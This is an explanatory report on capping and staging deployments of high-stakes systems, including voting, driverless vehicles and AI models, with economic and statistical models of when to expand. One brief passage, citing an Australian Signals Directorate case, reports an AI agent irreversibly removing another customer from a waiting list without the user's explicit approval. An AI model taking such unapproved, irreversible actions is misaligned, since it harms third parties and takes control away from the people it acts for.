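# Capped and staged deployment of high-stakes AI systems, with independent public testing before each expansion

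## What does it mean to cap a deployment, stage it and tie it to tests?

A region introduces online voting but limits it to at most 30% of its voters. Security specialists from outside the company that built the system, and any member of the public who wants to, then look for ways to break it. The region raises the limit only after they have finished and the company has fixed every serious flaw they found.

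Authorities and companies can cap a deployment, expand it in stages and test the system before each expansion. They use some or all of these measures to put a system into real use before they know how often it will fail. Switzerland has limited the share of its citizens who may vote online, and in 2026 AI companies have given some of their strongest models to selected customers before general release.

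Terms vary by field, but in this report a cap is a fixed upper limit on the number of people, units or uses allowed during a stage. A stage is a period of operation under one cap. When it ends, whoever is responsible raises, keeps or lowers the cap, or sets it to zero. A test gate is a rule that the next stage may not begin until the system has passed a named test. If the test is a search for flaws, everyone must know beforehand what counts as passing, for example that no unrepaired flaw above a certain severity remains when the search ends.

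An independent test is run by people whom the developer neither employs nor directs. A public test is open to outsiders in general, under published rules and often for a reward. If a ministry hires a university group to inspect a voting system privately, for example, the test is independent but not public. A public test can also be less than fully independent if the developer writes the rules and decides which reports count.

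### Kinds of cap, and reasons to raise one

A cap can apply to several different quantities:

- Share of people: a region opens online voting to 30% of its electorate.
- Number of units: a city licenses 50 driverless taxis.
- Kind of use: a hospital lets an AI program sort X-rays by urgency but not make diagnoses.
- Place: a delivery robot may operate in one district only.
- Dates: a permit covers a single election and lapses unless the government renews it.

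Limits on the kind of use are familiar in AI. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of ways to manage AI risk, describes contracts that require a developer's business customers to keep to a predefined scope. The aim is to stop customers from using a model in a setting it wasn't built and tested for, where it may be unsafe.

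The simplest trigger for expansion is a set date for the next stage. Waiting produces evidence only if someone uses the time to gather it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to publish AI models, ties the interval between stages to work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. It gives no standard interval, but says substantial research of this kind takes several weeks, months and sometimes years.

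Failure-free use is a stronger trigger. The cap rises after, say, six months or a million uses without a serious failure, provided that somebody would have noticed one. A test can add evidence that ordinary use does not, because testers deliberately try things that few normal users would. Finally, an official may decide whether to raise the cap, weighing all of this evidence along with cost and public opinion. This discretion lets the official respond to problems the rules don't cover, but it also lets a government expand a popular system on weak evidence. Many schemes combine these triggers, and then it matters which of them can block an expansion.

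### Four practices that people often confuse

Software companies routinely release new versions gradually. A company might send an update to 1% of its users and watch the crash reports for a few days before its own staff decide whether to widen the release. This works well for faults that appear quickly and that the company can fix by restoring the old version.

The purpose of a pilot study, by contrast, is to learn. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes how a business, hospital or public institution can adopt an AI system in a controlled setting while researchers monitor the effects. The researchers may interview staff, observe them at work or run an experiment that compares people with and without the system. A pilot can end with a written report and no expansion.

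In a staged release, the developer of an AI model widens access step by step. Each step may admit more users, offer a larger model or allow deeper access to it. Commonly, the developer first offers a hosted service, where customers send requests to the developer's computers, and eventually publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can copy them and run the model.

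A cap tied to a test takes part of the decision to expand away from the developer. The next stage may not begin until the system passes the named test, even if the current stage seems to be going well. Software rollouts, pilots and staged releases can include this requirement, but they do not have to.

The release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the classic staged release. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues text from a short prompt, and its developer, OpenAI, feared that people would use it to produce fake news. In February OpenAI published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers in a model). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report on the process, explains that the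 intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

Researchers outside OpenAI tested GPT-2. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that, with some further training, GPT-2 could generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI still published the full model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

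GPT-2 thus had stages but no cap on users, since anybody could download each version. It had no test gate either. In August OpenAI planned the last release for a few months later and said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change the plan, but it named no result that would stop the release. It is hard to tell whether the staging prevented any harm. No misuse was visible, but one would expect that too if the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build similar models without its help.

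A later proposal would have tied staged release more closely to testing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended audits during the staged release and a neutral "staged release board" to choose who received early access. The developer usually makes that choice, so an auditor who publishes an unflattering result may worry about losing access to the next model.

### What makes a use high-stakes

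These precautions take time and money, and they would be excessive for most software. They make sense where the harm from a failure is severe, hard to undo or hard to notice.

Severity is the most obvious of these. Gipiškis and colleagues follow the European Union's AI Act in defining risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a rare failure can still be a large risk if it kills someone or decides an election.

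Reversibility matters separately, because even frequent errors can be tolerable if they are easy to correct. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, described a small case from August 2026 in which an AI agent (a program that takes actions on a user's behalf) removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

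Staging is harder when harm is hard to notice. A driverless car that hits a wall leaves wreckage, but voting software that silently changes a vote may leave nothing the voter can see, unless the system offers some way to check. After a year without reported failures, officials cannot tell from the reports alone whether the software worked or its failures went unnoticed.

### What a cap does by itself

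Suppose a system has a flaw that harms 1 user in 1,000, and nobody knows about it. The expected number of people harmed is the number of users multiplied by the chance of harm to each:

- under a cap of 10,000 users: 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 people
- with full release to 10 million users: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000 people

The cap reduces the expected harm a thousandfold, but each user faces the same risk because the flaw is still there. If the first stage ends before anyone finds the flaw and the operator then releases the system to everyone, the other 9,990 people will be harmed later. The benefit lasts only if someone finds the flaw while the cap is in force.

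The multiplication is also valid only if a flaw harms users one at a time and nobody else is at risk. Neither condition holds in an election. If a candidate wins by 51,000 votes to 49,000, with 30,000 of those votes cast online, an attacker who switches 1,001 online votes, about one in thirty, reverses the result for everybody, including the 70,000 people who voted on paper. The 30% cap limits how many votes the attacker can reach, which would defeat the attack in a lopsided contest but not in a close one. Pedestrians near a driverless car and the customer who lost a place on the waiting list also bear a risk from a system they never chose to use.

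Other gaps depend on what the cap counts. A cap on the number of users does not limit how often each one uses the system, so a single malicious customer might do more damage than thousands of ordinary ones. The cap may also not count use inside the developing company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call it internal deployment when a company makes an AI system available only within its own organisation. They expect the most advanced systems to be used this way before any outside customer has access.

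A cap also fails once copies of the model leak. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. From then on, the company could not limit the number of users.

### What recent guidance recommends

Incremental release now appears in guidance from governments, researchers and industry. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in other countries, advises organisations to introduce AI agents in phases and to increase their access and autonomy as operators learn the agents' limitations. This approach caps what the system may do. An agent might begin in a sandbox, an environment isolated from an organisation's real systems, and gain permissions later. ASD repeated the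 point in July 2026, telling organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses (ASD 2026).

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must reduce unacceptable risks to an acceptable level before they proceed. Staging access to the model is one measure they may use, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a commentary on the code.

Guidance for models with published weights is stricter about order, because the last stage is irreversible. While a model runs only as a hosted service, the developer can update or withdraw every instance with little disruption, as Gipiškis and colleagues point out, but it cannot do so once the weights are published. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) therefore recommends that developers of models near the frontier begin with a closed or restricted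 release. They should publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over "a sufficient time period", during which they also carry out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other evaluations.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats staged or restricted release as a middle course between full release and suspension. Full release is for models whose remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after outsiders have modified them, and suspension is for models that cross a "red line" such as a dangerous level of skill in cyberattacks. The framework's example of staged release is GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Vetted security partners evaluated it in controlled settings before access was broadened, and the weights were published only after safety evaluations were complete. This resembles a test gate, but the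 example comes from an interested party, since Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, co-wrote the framework.

Most of this advice is qualitative. It uses words such as "sufficient" and "progressively" where a cap would need a number, which leaves the developer or operator a lot of discretion. The evidence behind it is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited, partly because too few companies report incidents or monitor for them.

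Weidinger and colleagues identify two weaknesses of pilots and staged releases. Results from a limited setting may not carry over to a new one, and a small trial can mislead even about the same setting, because wide adoption changes that setting. An AI program that polishes application letters may win a few job applicants more interviews, but the advantage may disappear once all applicants use it. Wide adoption could be more dangerous for a voting system, because an attacker who ignores a trial with 500 voters may target the system once it can decide an election.

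The other weakness is that a realistic pilot requires some real deployment, which exposes people to the risk being studied. A mock election would put no real votes at risk, but officials would learn less from it because attackers would have little reason to try and voters little reason to check their ballots carefully.

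## Why limit a system that has already passed its tests?

A system that has passed its tests is more likely to be safe, but it may still be dangerous. Suppose half of all new systems are dangerous, and a test catches three in four of the dangerous ones without ever failing a safe one. Out of 200 systems, 100 safe ones and 25 dangerous ones would pass, so one in five of the systems that passed would be dangerous.

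Operators can learn more by letting more people use the system, but they may be unable to withdraw it if it proves harmful. They can also limit its use and wait for slow side effects to appear, but most people go without its benefits in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls these learning by doing and learning by waiting. A cap gives up some benefit now to reduce the loss if the system is harmful. A small calculation shows when that trade is worthwhile.

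### A two-period example

Suppose a system has passed its tests and has a 0.8 probability of being good. If everyone uses it, it brings a benefit of 1 per period if it is good and causes a loss of h if it is bad. Both the benefit and the loss are proportional to the number of users.

The operator can launch to everyone at once, with no way back. Or it can admit 10% of users in period one, learn from them whether the system is good, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. Over two periods the expected values are:

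- full launch: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2h = 1.6 − 0.4h
- staged launch: 0.8 × (0.1 + 1) − 0.2 × 0.1h = 0.88 − 0.02h

If a bad system is very harmful, with h = 6, the full launch is worth −0.8 and the staged launch 0.76. If h = 1, the full launch is worth 1.2 and the staged launch only 0.86, because the cap withholds a probably good system from 90% of its users for a whole period. The two launches are worth the same when h is about 1.9, so staging is better once a bad system does roughly twice as much harm as a good one does good, even though the system is probably good. If the first 10% of users are also stuck with a bad system, this threshold rises only to 2.

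Whether operators can undo a full launch makes a large difference. If they can, a bad system does its damage for one period instead of two, and the full launch is worth 1.6 − 0.2h.

| Loss h from a bad system | Full launch, permanent | Full launch, reversible | 10% first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.86 |
| 1.9 | 0.84 | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

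The break-even point rises to 4, where one period of full use also has an expected value of zero (0.8 − 0.2 × 4). Below 4, each extra user in period one adds a benefit on average, so the cap only reduces the expected benefit. Above 4, each extra user adds a loss on average, so the operator should expose only as many people as it needs to find out whether the system is safe.

All of this assumes that the 10% stage always exposes a bad system. Suppose instead that it does so with probability d, and that the operator expands whenever no problem has been found. With h = 6, the staged launch is then worth 0.76 − 1.2 × (1 − d), because an undetected bad system harms everyone in period two. If the first stage exposes half of all bad systems, the value drops to 0.16. If it exposes fewer than about 37%, the operator would do better not to launch. It must expose more than 70% for the staged launch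 to be better than a full launch that the operator can reverse.

Tests during the first stage can raise d without exposing more people. (How much failure-free use justifies a given next stage is a statistical question of its own.)

### Does the evidence come from use or from time?

Economists disagree about how fast a risky technology should spread, largely because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

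Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If disaster strikes, some sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each year without a disaster makes one less likely, no matter how many sectors have switched. The best policy in their model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows, usually slowly at first and faster later.

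Their numerical illustration assumes a 20% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using it could not switch back. Under their formula, the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60.

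In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The schedule also depends heavily on guesses, such as damages of one to five times a sector's output, and they stress how uncertain these values are.

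Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. People discover a harm only through use of the technology, and the chance of discovering it equals the scale of use as a share of full scale. A 10% first stage in the two-period example would then reveal the harm in only 10% of bad systems. With h = 6 and a reversible launch, going to full scale at once is still worth 0.4, while starting at 10% and expanding unless harm appears is worth −0.32.

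If nobody can reverse the launch, Gans finds that a first stage of intermediate size can be best. In the example with h = 3, the best first stage is two thirds of users, which is worth 0.47. A full launch is worth 0.40. A 10% stage is worth only 0.27, because such a small stage delays the benefits and rarely reveals the flaw.

Gans calls learning without deployment "lab learning" and thinks it works when the laboratory resembles the real world, as it often does for drugs and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people react. For example, researchers cannot easily find out in a laboratory how years of access to AI will change the way students study.

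Many security flaws are closer to the laboratory case. For example, a specialist can find an error in vote-counting software before anyone has voted. Gans assumes that how much people learn depends on how many of them are exposed. Testing by outsiders weakens that link, which is the best economic reason for combining a cap with testing. Such testing doesn't help with harms that appear only at full scale.

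### Why a hard cap can beat a tax

So far we have assumed that the operator wants what is best for society, but a firm may not. Suppose the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, so that a loss of 6 to society is a loss of 1.5 to the firm. A permanent full launch is then worth 1.0 to the firm and a staged launch 0.85, so it will choose the full launch, even though that is worth −0.8 to society as a whole.

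The usual remedy in economics is a tax that makes the firm pay for the harm it causes to others. But the firm may also know more than the regulator, who may not even know what kind of thing the firm is likely to learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that protects the regulator best in this situation. They judge each possible rule by its result when the firm learns in the way that is worst for the regulator.

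Under the best scheme, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part, equal to what it would expect to gain by developing up to a set limit. It pays nothing more for development below the limit and may not go beyond it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this limit a hard quota and set it where the combined expected gains of the firm and the regulator are largest, given what both believe at the start.

Because the firm pays no tax below the limit, it stays responsive to bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that, given the same information, the firm always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. So if the firm learns something that makes it want to stop early, the regulator would want it to stop too. A tax on each step could make the firm stop when continuing would be better for society.

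The limit guards against weak optimism, when the firm is just confident enough to continue but the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop. Suppose the firm gains 1 for each unit it develops if the technology is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while a bad technology also makes society lose an additional amount equal to the square of the number of units. A firm that puts the chance of a good technology at 51% expects to gain 0.02 per unit, so it develops as much as it can. Society then expects to lose about 49 at 10 units and about 4,900 at 100 units. With a moderate tax per unit, the firm must be somewhat more confident to continue, but once it is, it still develops as much as it can. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale would work, but it would effectively be a cap.

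With the hard quota, the worst outcome is that the firm learns nothing and expands to the limit. Anything it does learn can only lead it to stop earlier, when stopping is the better choice. But the limit also holds back a firm with excellent evidence that its technology is good, because the regulator cannot tell strong optimism from weak. A regulator with a fair idea of what the firm will learn might do better with a more tailored rule.

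### A cap that moves with the evidence

A fixed cap makes sense only while the regulator learns nothing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026) models a regulator and a firm that learn from both scale and the passage of time. The model assumes that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and that scale can never fall.

The paper studies an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may grow in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. The firm may go more slowly, and pays no tax or fee below the cap. In the two-period example with h = 6, the cap would be 10% in period one. In period two it would rise to 100% if the regulator had learned that the system was good, and stay at 10% if it had learned that the system was bad, since in this model nobody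 can withdraw what is already deployed.

By Theorem 1, this rule gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever else the firm may learn and however strongly its interests favour growth. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose, so that path sets an upper bound on the guarantee. The rest of the proof, which is much harder, shows that the speed limit always achieves at least this bound. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because of what it knows or expects to learn, and its caution benefits society as well as the firm.

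Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A rule is time-consistent if, at every later point, no replacement would do at least as well in every case the regulator considers possible and better in some. Without this property, firms may expect the regulator to change the rule and may even act to provoke a change.

Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the outset but reward the firm for reaching the cap. Once development is under way, the regulator would do better to drop the reward, because it discourages a firm with bad news from stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has finitely many possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and robust to the firm's knowledge and preferences.

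This supports raising caps in response to evidence, but it doesn't show what any cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. A regulator that has to take the firm's word for everything has no sound basis for raising a cap, so it needs its own expertise or independent tests.

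### What happens if the assumptions fail

Both theorems assume two possible states, one in which the technology is beneficial at every scale, and more so as it grows, and one in which it is harmful at every scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 results extend to more than two states, but the theorems on speed limits do not cover a system that is useful when small and dangerous when large. Online voting might be such a system, since attackers may ignore a small trial, and a good record at 10% would then be weak evidence of safety at 50%.

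The case for limits depends just as much on whether a launch can be reversed. If the regulator can order a system back to a smaller scale, a mistake lasts only until somebody notices it. Allowing a large initial deployment, with a power to shut the system down, may then work better than limiting how fast it expands. Reversibility is often a matter of degree. A company can switch off a hosted AI service in minutes, but a hospital that depends on it may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

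For a cap to help, the firm must also give harm too little weight, or benefits too much, compared with society. A manufacturer that pays for every accident but collects only a small part of the benefit has the opposite bias, and may expand too slowly. A cap cannot make it expand faster, so a subsidy would be more useful.

### Testing, approval and liability

Making firms pay for the harm they cause is attractive because the regulator does not have to predict the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have changed their minds about how much this approach can achieve. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough to reach the best outcome for society. If tests were cheap, however, combining mandatory testing with liability came close, even when developers could not pay for all the damage.

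In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop liability from the recommended policy. They now assume that developers are sincerely more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are. Full liability does not restrain a developer who expects no damage. In the two-period example with h = 6, a developer who puts the chance of a bad system at 2% instead of 20% prefers a permanent full launch, valued at 1.72, to a staged one, valued at 1.07, even if it must pay for all the harm. An upfront tax could correct for the developer's optimism only if the regulator knew its extent, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

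The proposed solution has two steps. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system fully or must try it on a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator approves wider release or orders a withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs and the developer can never pay more than its revenue.

They also derive how large the trial should be. The chance of learning rises with the number of users, but each additional user adds less than the one before. In one version of their formula, a trial with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee learning has a 50% chance of it. The ideal trial is larger if a good decision afterwards is worth more, and smaller if each user adds more expected harm during the trial.

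This result depends on the model measuring welfare by the regulator's beliefs, a choice that favours the regulator. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the optimistic developer is right, the cap delays a good system and the liability rule would have done better. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little. Liability works badly when harm is hard to measure or to trace to one developer, as it would be if software silently altered votes.

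They also conclude that the regulator should either permit or forbid an irreversible release outright, because their irreversible case has no second decision for a trial to inform. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, the regulator cannot reverse a release but can still decide whether to expand it, so a small first stage is still useful.

Regulators can use liability and caps together. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that payments after the fact, limited by what a firm can afford, reduce the conflict between firm and regulator but do not remove it. It seems sensible to use both where harm is visible and to rely more on the cap where it is not.

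### The cost of delay

Delaying expansion can lead to deaths. Suppose a medical system works and would save 1,000 lives a year at full scale. Keeping it at 10% of that scale for a year then means 900 deaths that it would have prevented. Officials may be tempted to give these deaths too little weight because nobody can identify the people the system would have saved, whereas the victims of a faulty system may appear in the newspapers.

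The two-period example already counts this loss. With an 80% chance that the system is good, the cap loses 720 lives on average. It is still better than a permanent full launch if a bad system would kill more than about 1,900 people a year. If a bad system would kill 1,000 a year, the cap loses more lives than it saves. The objection is therefore correct for systems whose possible harm is modest or quickly reversible, and a cap on such systems needs another justification.

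Acemoglu and Lensman's very slow schedules depend partly on delay causing only a small loss. They discount the future at 4% a year. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, its output over all future years is worth 500 times that of the first year, so losing the first year gives up only 0.2% of the total. A disaster that a sector cannot escape also lasts for all those years, so avoiding it takes priority. But the calculation concerns a single representative household that lives forever, while a patient who dies during the first year gets no benefit from later output.

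Regulation may also discourage work on new systems before any cap applies. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Their evidence concerns liability, but a firm that expects a cap to hold it at 10% for years may react similarly.

The benefit lost to a capped stage depends on how long the stage lasts. If a 10% stage gives the same information in a quarter of a period, the break-even loss in the example falls from 1.9 to about 0.46, and the stage becomes worthwhile for much less dangerous systems. Paying for faster tests can therefore be better than arguing about the size of the cap. It also helps to start with the people who have the most to gain, as long as they are not also the people most at risk. If the first 10% of users account for 40% of the benefit, the expected benefit lost to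 the delay falls by a third.

Koh and Sanguanmoo write that holding up progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy". In the example, with h = 6, the staged launch is worth 0.76 if officials lift the cap on a good system after one period, but 0.04 if they leave it at 10%.

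## How much failure-free use justifies a larger stage?

A run of uses without a failure puts an upper bound on how often a system can plausibly fail. If each use fails with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure probability per use after n failure-free uses, a shortcut called the rule of three.

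After 10,000 failure-free uses, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3 in 10,000, so a stage of 100,000 uses could still contain about 30 failures. If an operator wants to expect no more than one failure in the next stage, even with the true failure probability at the bound, that stage can be at most a third as large as all the use so far. At this pace, it takes about 24 stages to get from 10,000 uses to 10 million.

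*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the failure probability were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. The probability that the system is below the bound also depends on what people knew about it beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

For rare and severe harms, the rule requires a very large amount of use. US drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average US driver. The rule of three gives the same figure. Strong prior evidence reduces the requirement, but it remains more than a test fleet could easily drive. Someone who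 was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022).

### A more modest claim

Bishop and his co-authors at City, University of London propose that whoever decides on an expansion should ask how likely the system is to get through the next stage without a failure. Answering that question requires much less evidence than supporting a claim about the system's failure rate over its lifetime.

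The rule of three is a poor guide to how much failure-free use justifies a larger stage, because it means assuming the system has the highest failure rate the rule allows, when it may have no dangerous fault at all. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per 10,000 uses. A system that failed that often would have a 95% chance of getting through only about 170 more uses without a failure, so 10,000 clean uses would justify almost no further use.

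Bishop and colleagues therefore start with P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause the harm of concern. Someone has to estimate P before deployment, from evidence about how the developer built and tested the system. In the earlier example, one in five of the systems that passed their test was dangerous, so P would be 0.8.

The confidence in the next stage then follows in four steps:

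1. A fault-free system always gets through its past use without failing. A faulty one does so with some probability x. The overall chance of a clean record is P + (1 − P)x.
2. Let the next stage contain k times as much use as the past. If the faulty system fails with probability q per use, it survives n past uses with probability x = (1 − q)^n. It survives the past and the next stage together with probability (1 − q)^(n + kn), which equals x^(k+1). The overall chance that both are clean is P + (1 − P)x^(k+1).
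3. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability of a clean next stage, given a clean record: (P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x).
4. Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses whichever value makes the result smallest.

With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the formula gives 0.989 for x = 0.1, 0.949 for x = 0.5, 0.940 for x = 0.7 and 0.963 for x = 0.9. The lowest value is near x = 0.7, so the assessor can be at least 94% confident that the next stage will contain no failure.

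The worst case is a fault that is neither very common nor very rare. If the record consists of 10,000 uses, x = 0.7 describes a fault that causes a failure about once in 28,000 uses. Such a fault has a 70% chance of causing no failures in the first 10,000 uses and an 83% chance of causing at least one in the next 50,000. A fault that causes a failure once in 4,000 uses would probably have appeared already, and one that causes a failure once in 100,000 would more likely than not stay hidden through the next stage too.

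Real faulty systems would not all fail at the same rate, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a single rate is the worst case. If the rates vary, the faulty systems that get through past use without failing are mostly those with lower rates, which are also less likely to fail in the future. The minimum therefore holds however the failure rates vary. This reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference, updates a prior belief using evidence. The assessor has to specify only one or a few features of that belief, and the method fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible.

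Guessing how failure probabilities are distributed among faulty systems can lead to serious overconfidence. Assuming that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely makes a short clean record seem to rule out a faulty system, because almost all faulty systems would then fail within a few uses. The assumption looks very cautious because the average faulty system would fail half the time. Yet with P = 0.9 and 10,000 clean uses, it gives 99.999% confidence in the next 50,000 uses, while the conservative method gives 94%.

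### How much of the confidence comes from the record?

Bishop and colleagues tabulate the P an assessor needs for a given confidence that the next stage will be free of failures. These are some of their rows:

| Next stage as a multiple of past use (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
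| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

An expansion from 10,000 clean uses to a stage of 100,000 corresponds to the top row. Reaching 95% confidence then requires a P of 0.93, so the clean record adds only two percentage points. It adds much more when the next stage is smaller. If the next stage is as large as all past use, a P of 0.82 is enough for 95% confidence. If P is only 0.5, 10,000 clean uses justify 2,000 more at that level of confidence.

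With P = 0.92, each stage can be five times as large as all the use before it, and the operator can go from 10,000 uses to more than 10 million in 4 stages. Under the rule of three, the same growth took 24 stages. The two methods use different standards of risk, but most of the difference in the number of stages comes from P.

Each of those stages carries a risk of up to 5%, but the total chance of a failure over any number of stages is at most 1 − P, or 8% here, because a fault-free system never fails. The first stage has no earlier record of use to draw on, so the method can guarantee only a probability of P that it will pass without a failure. If P is 0.8 and the first stage is long, the chance of a failure in it could be close to 20%.

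Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini think something like this already happens in aviation, although regulators do not describe it this way (*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, 2014). An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand, far too few to support a prediction about the whole lifetime. But regulators certifying a new type need confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet. Those six months then provide the evidence for the next six, with more aircraft.

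### From uses to months

Bishop and colleagues define the confidence horizon as k times the past use. Officials usually need to know how many months that horizon will last, which depends on how fast the system spreads.

If the number of vehicles in a fleet stays the same, the conversion is easy. With k = 5, two clean months give enough confidence for the next ten. If the fleet grows, the same amount of future use is over sooner. Suppose new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, starting from none. The number of vehicles is then proportional to the time elapsed, t, and their total use is proportional to t². The horizon ends at the time t + h when total use has reached k + 1 times its present level:

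(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

For k = 5, h is about 1.45t, so one failure-free year supports almost a year and a half of further growth. A fleet of constant size would be supported for five more years of use. For k = 3, the horizon equals the time elapsed. The horizon doesn't depend on the rate of production, as long as that rate stays constant.

A sudden increase in pace shortens the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples with k = 5, production has run steadily for five years and the horizon is 7.2 years. If a second identical factory opens, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. If production instead quadruples, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three years to recover.

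Their most useful example for a staged deployment concerns driverless vehicles in a restricted setting, such as heavy trucks in an open-cast mine. Five pilot vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. P is 0.92, so k is 5 and the horizon is 600 vehicle-months. The five vehicles alone would take ten years to reach that horizon, but the operator adds 10 vehicles every month, so the fleet reaches it in 10 months.

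If officials think 10 months is too short, the operator can add 3 vehicles a month for the first year and 10 a month after that. The horizon then never falls below 15.4 months, but the fleet has 41 vehicles at month 36 instead of 125.

### Where does P come from?

Everything above depends on P, which is the hardest number to justify. Experts have been badly wrong about software they had tested at great expense. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

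Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that if a developer's earlier products were built in the same way and turned out to have no dangerous faults, the next one probably has none either. But even a product that has run for years may contain a fault that nobody has triggered, and good data on how well development methods prevent faults are rare. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a particular set of requirements would ever fail because of a fault those requirements should have prevented. The answers would be opinions, although someone could compare them with the histories of real systems.

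It is not credible that a complex system has a substantial chance of being fault-free. Bishop and colleagues accept this for the control software of driverless cars, which depends heavily on machine learning. They think such a chance could be plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle, if the vehicle works in a controlled environment.

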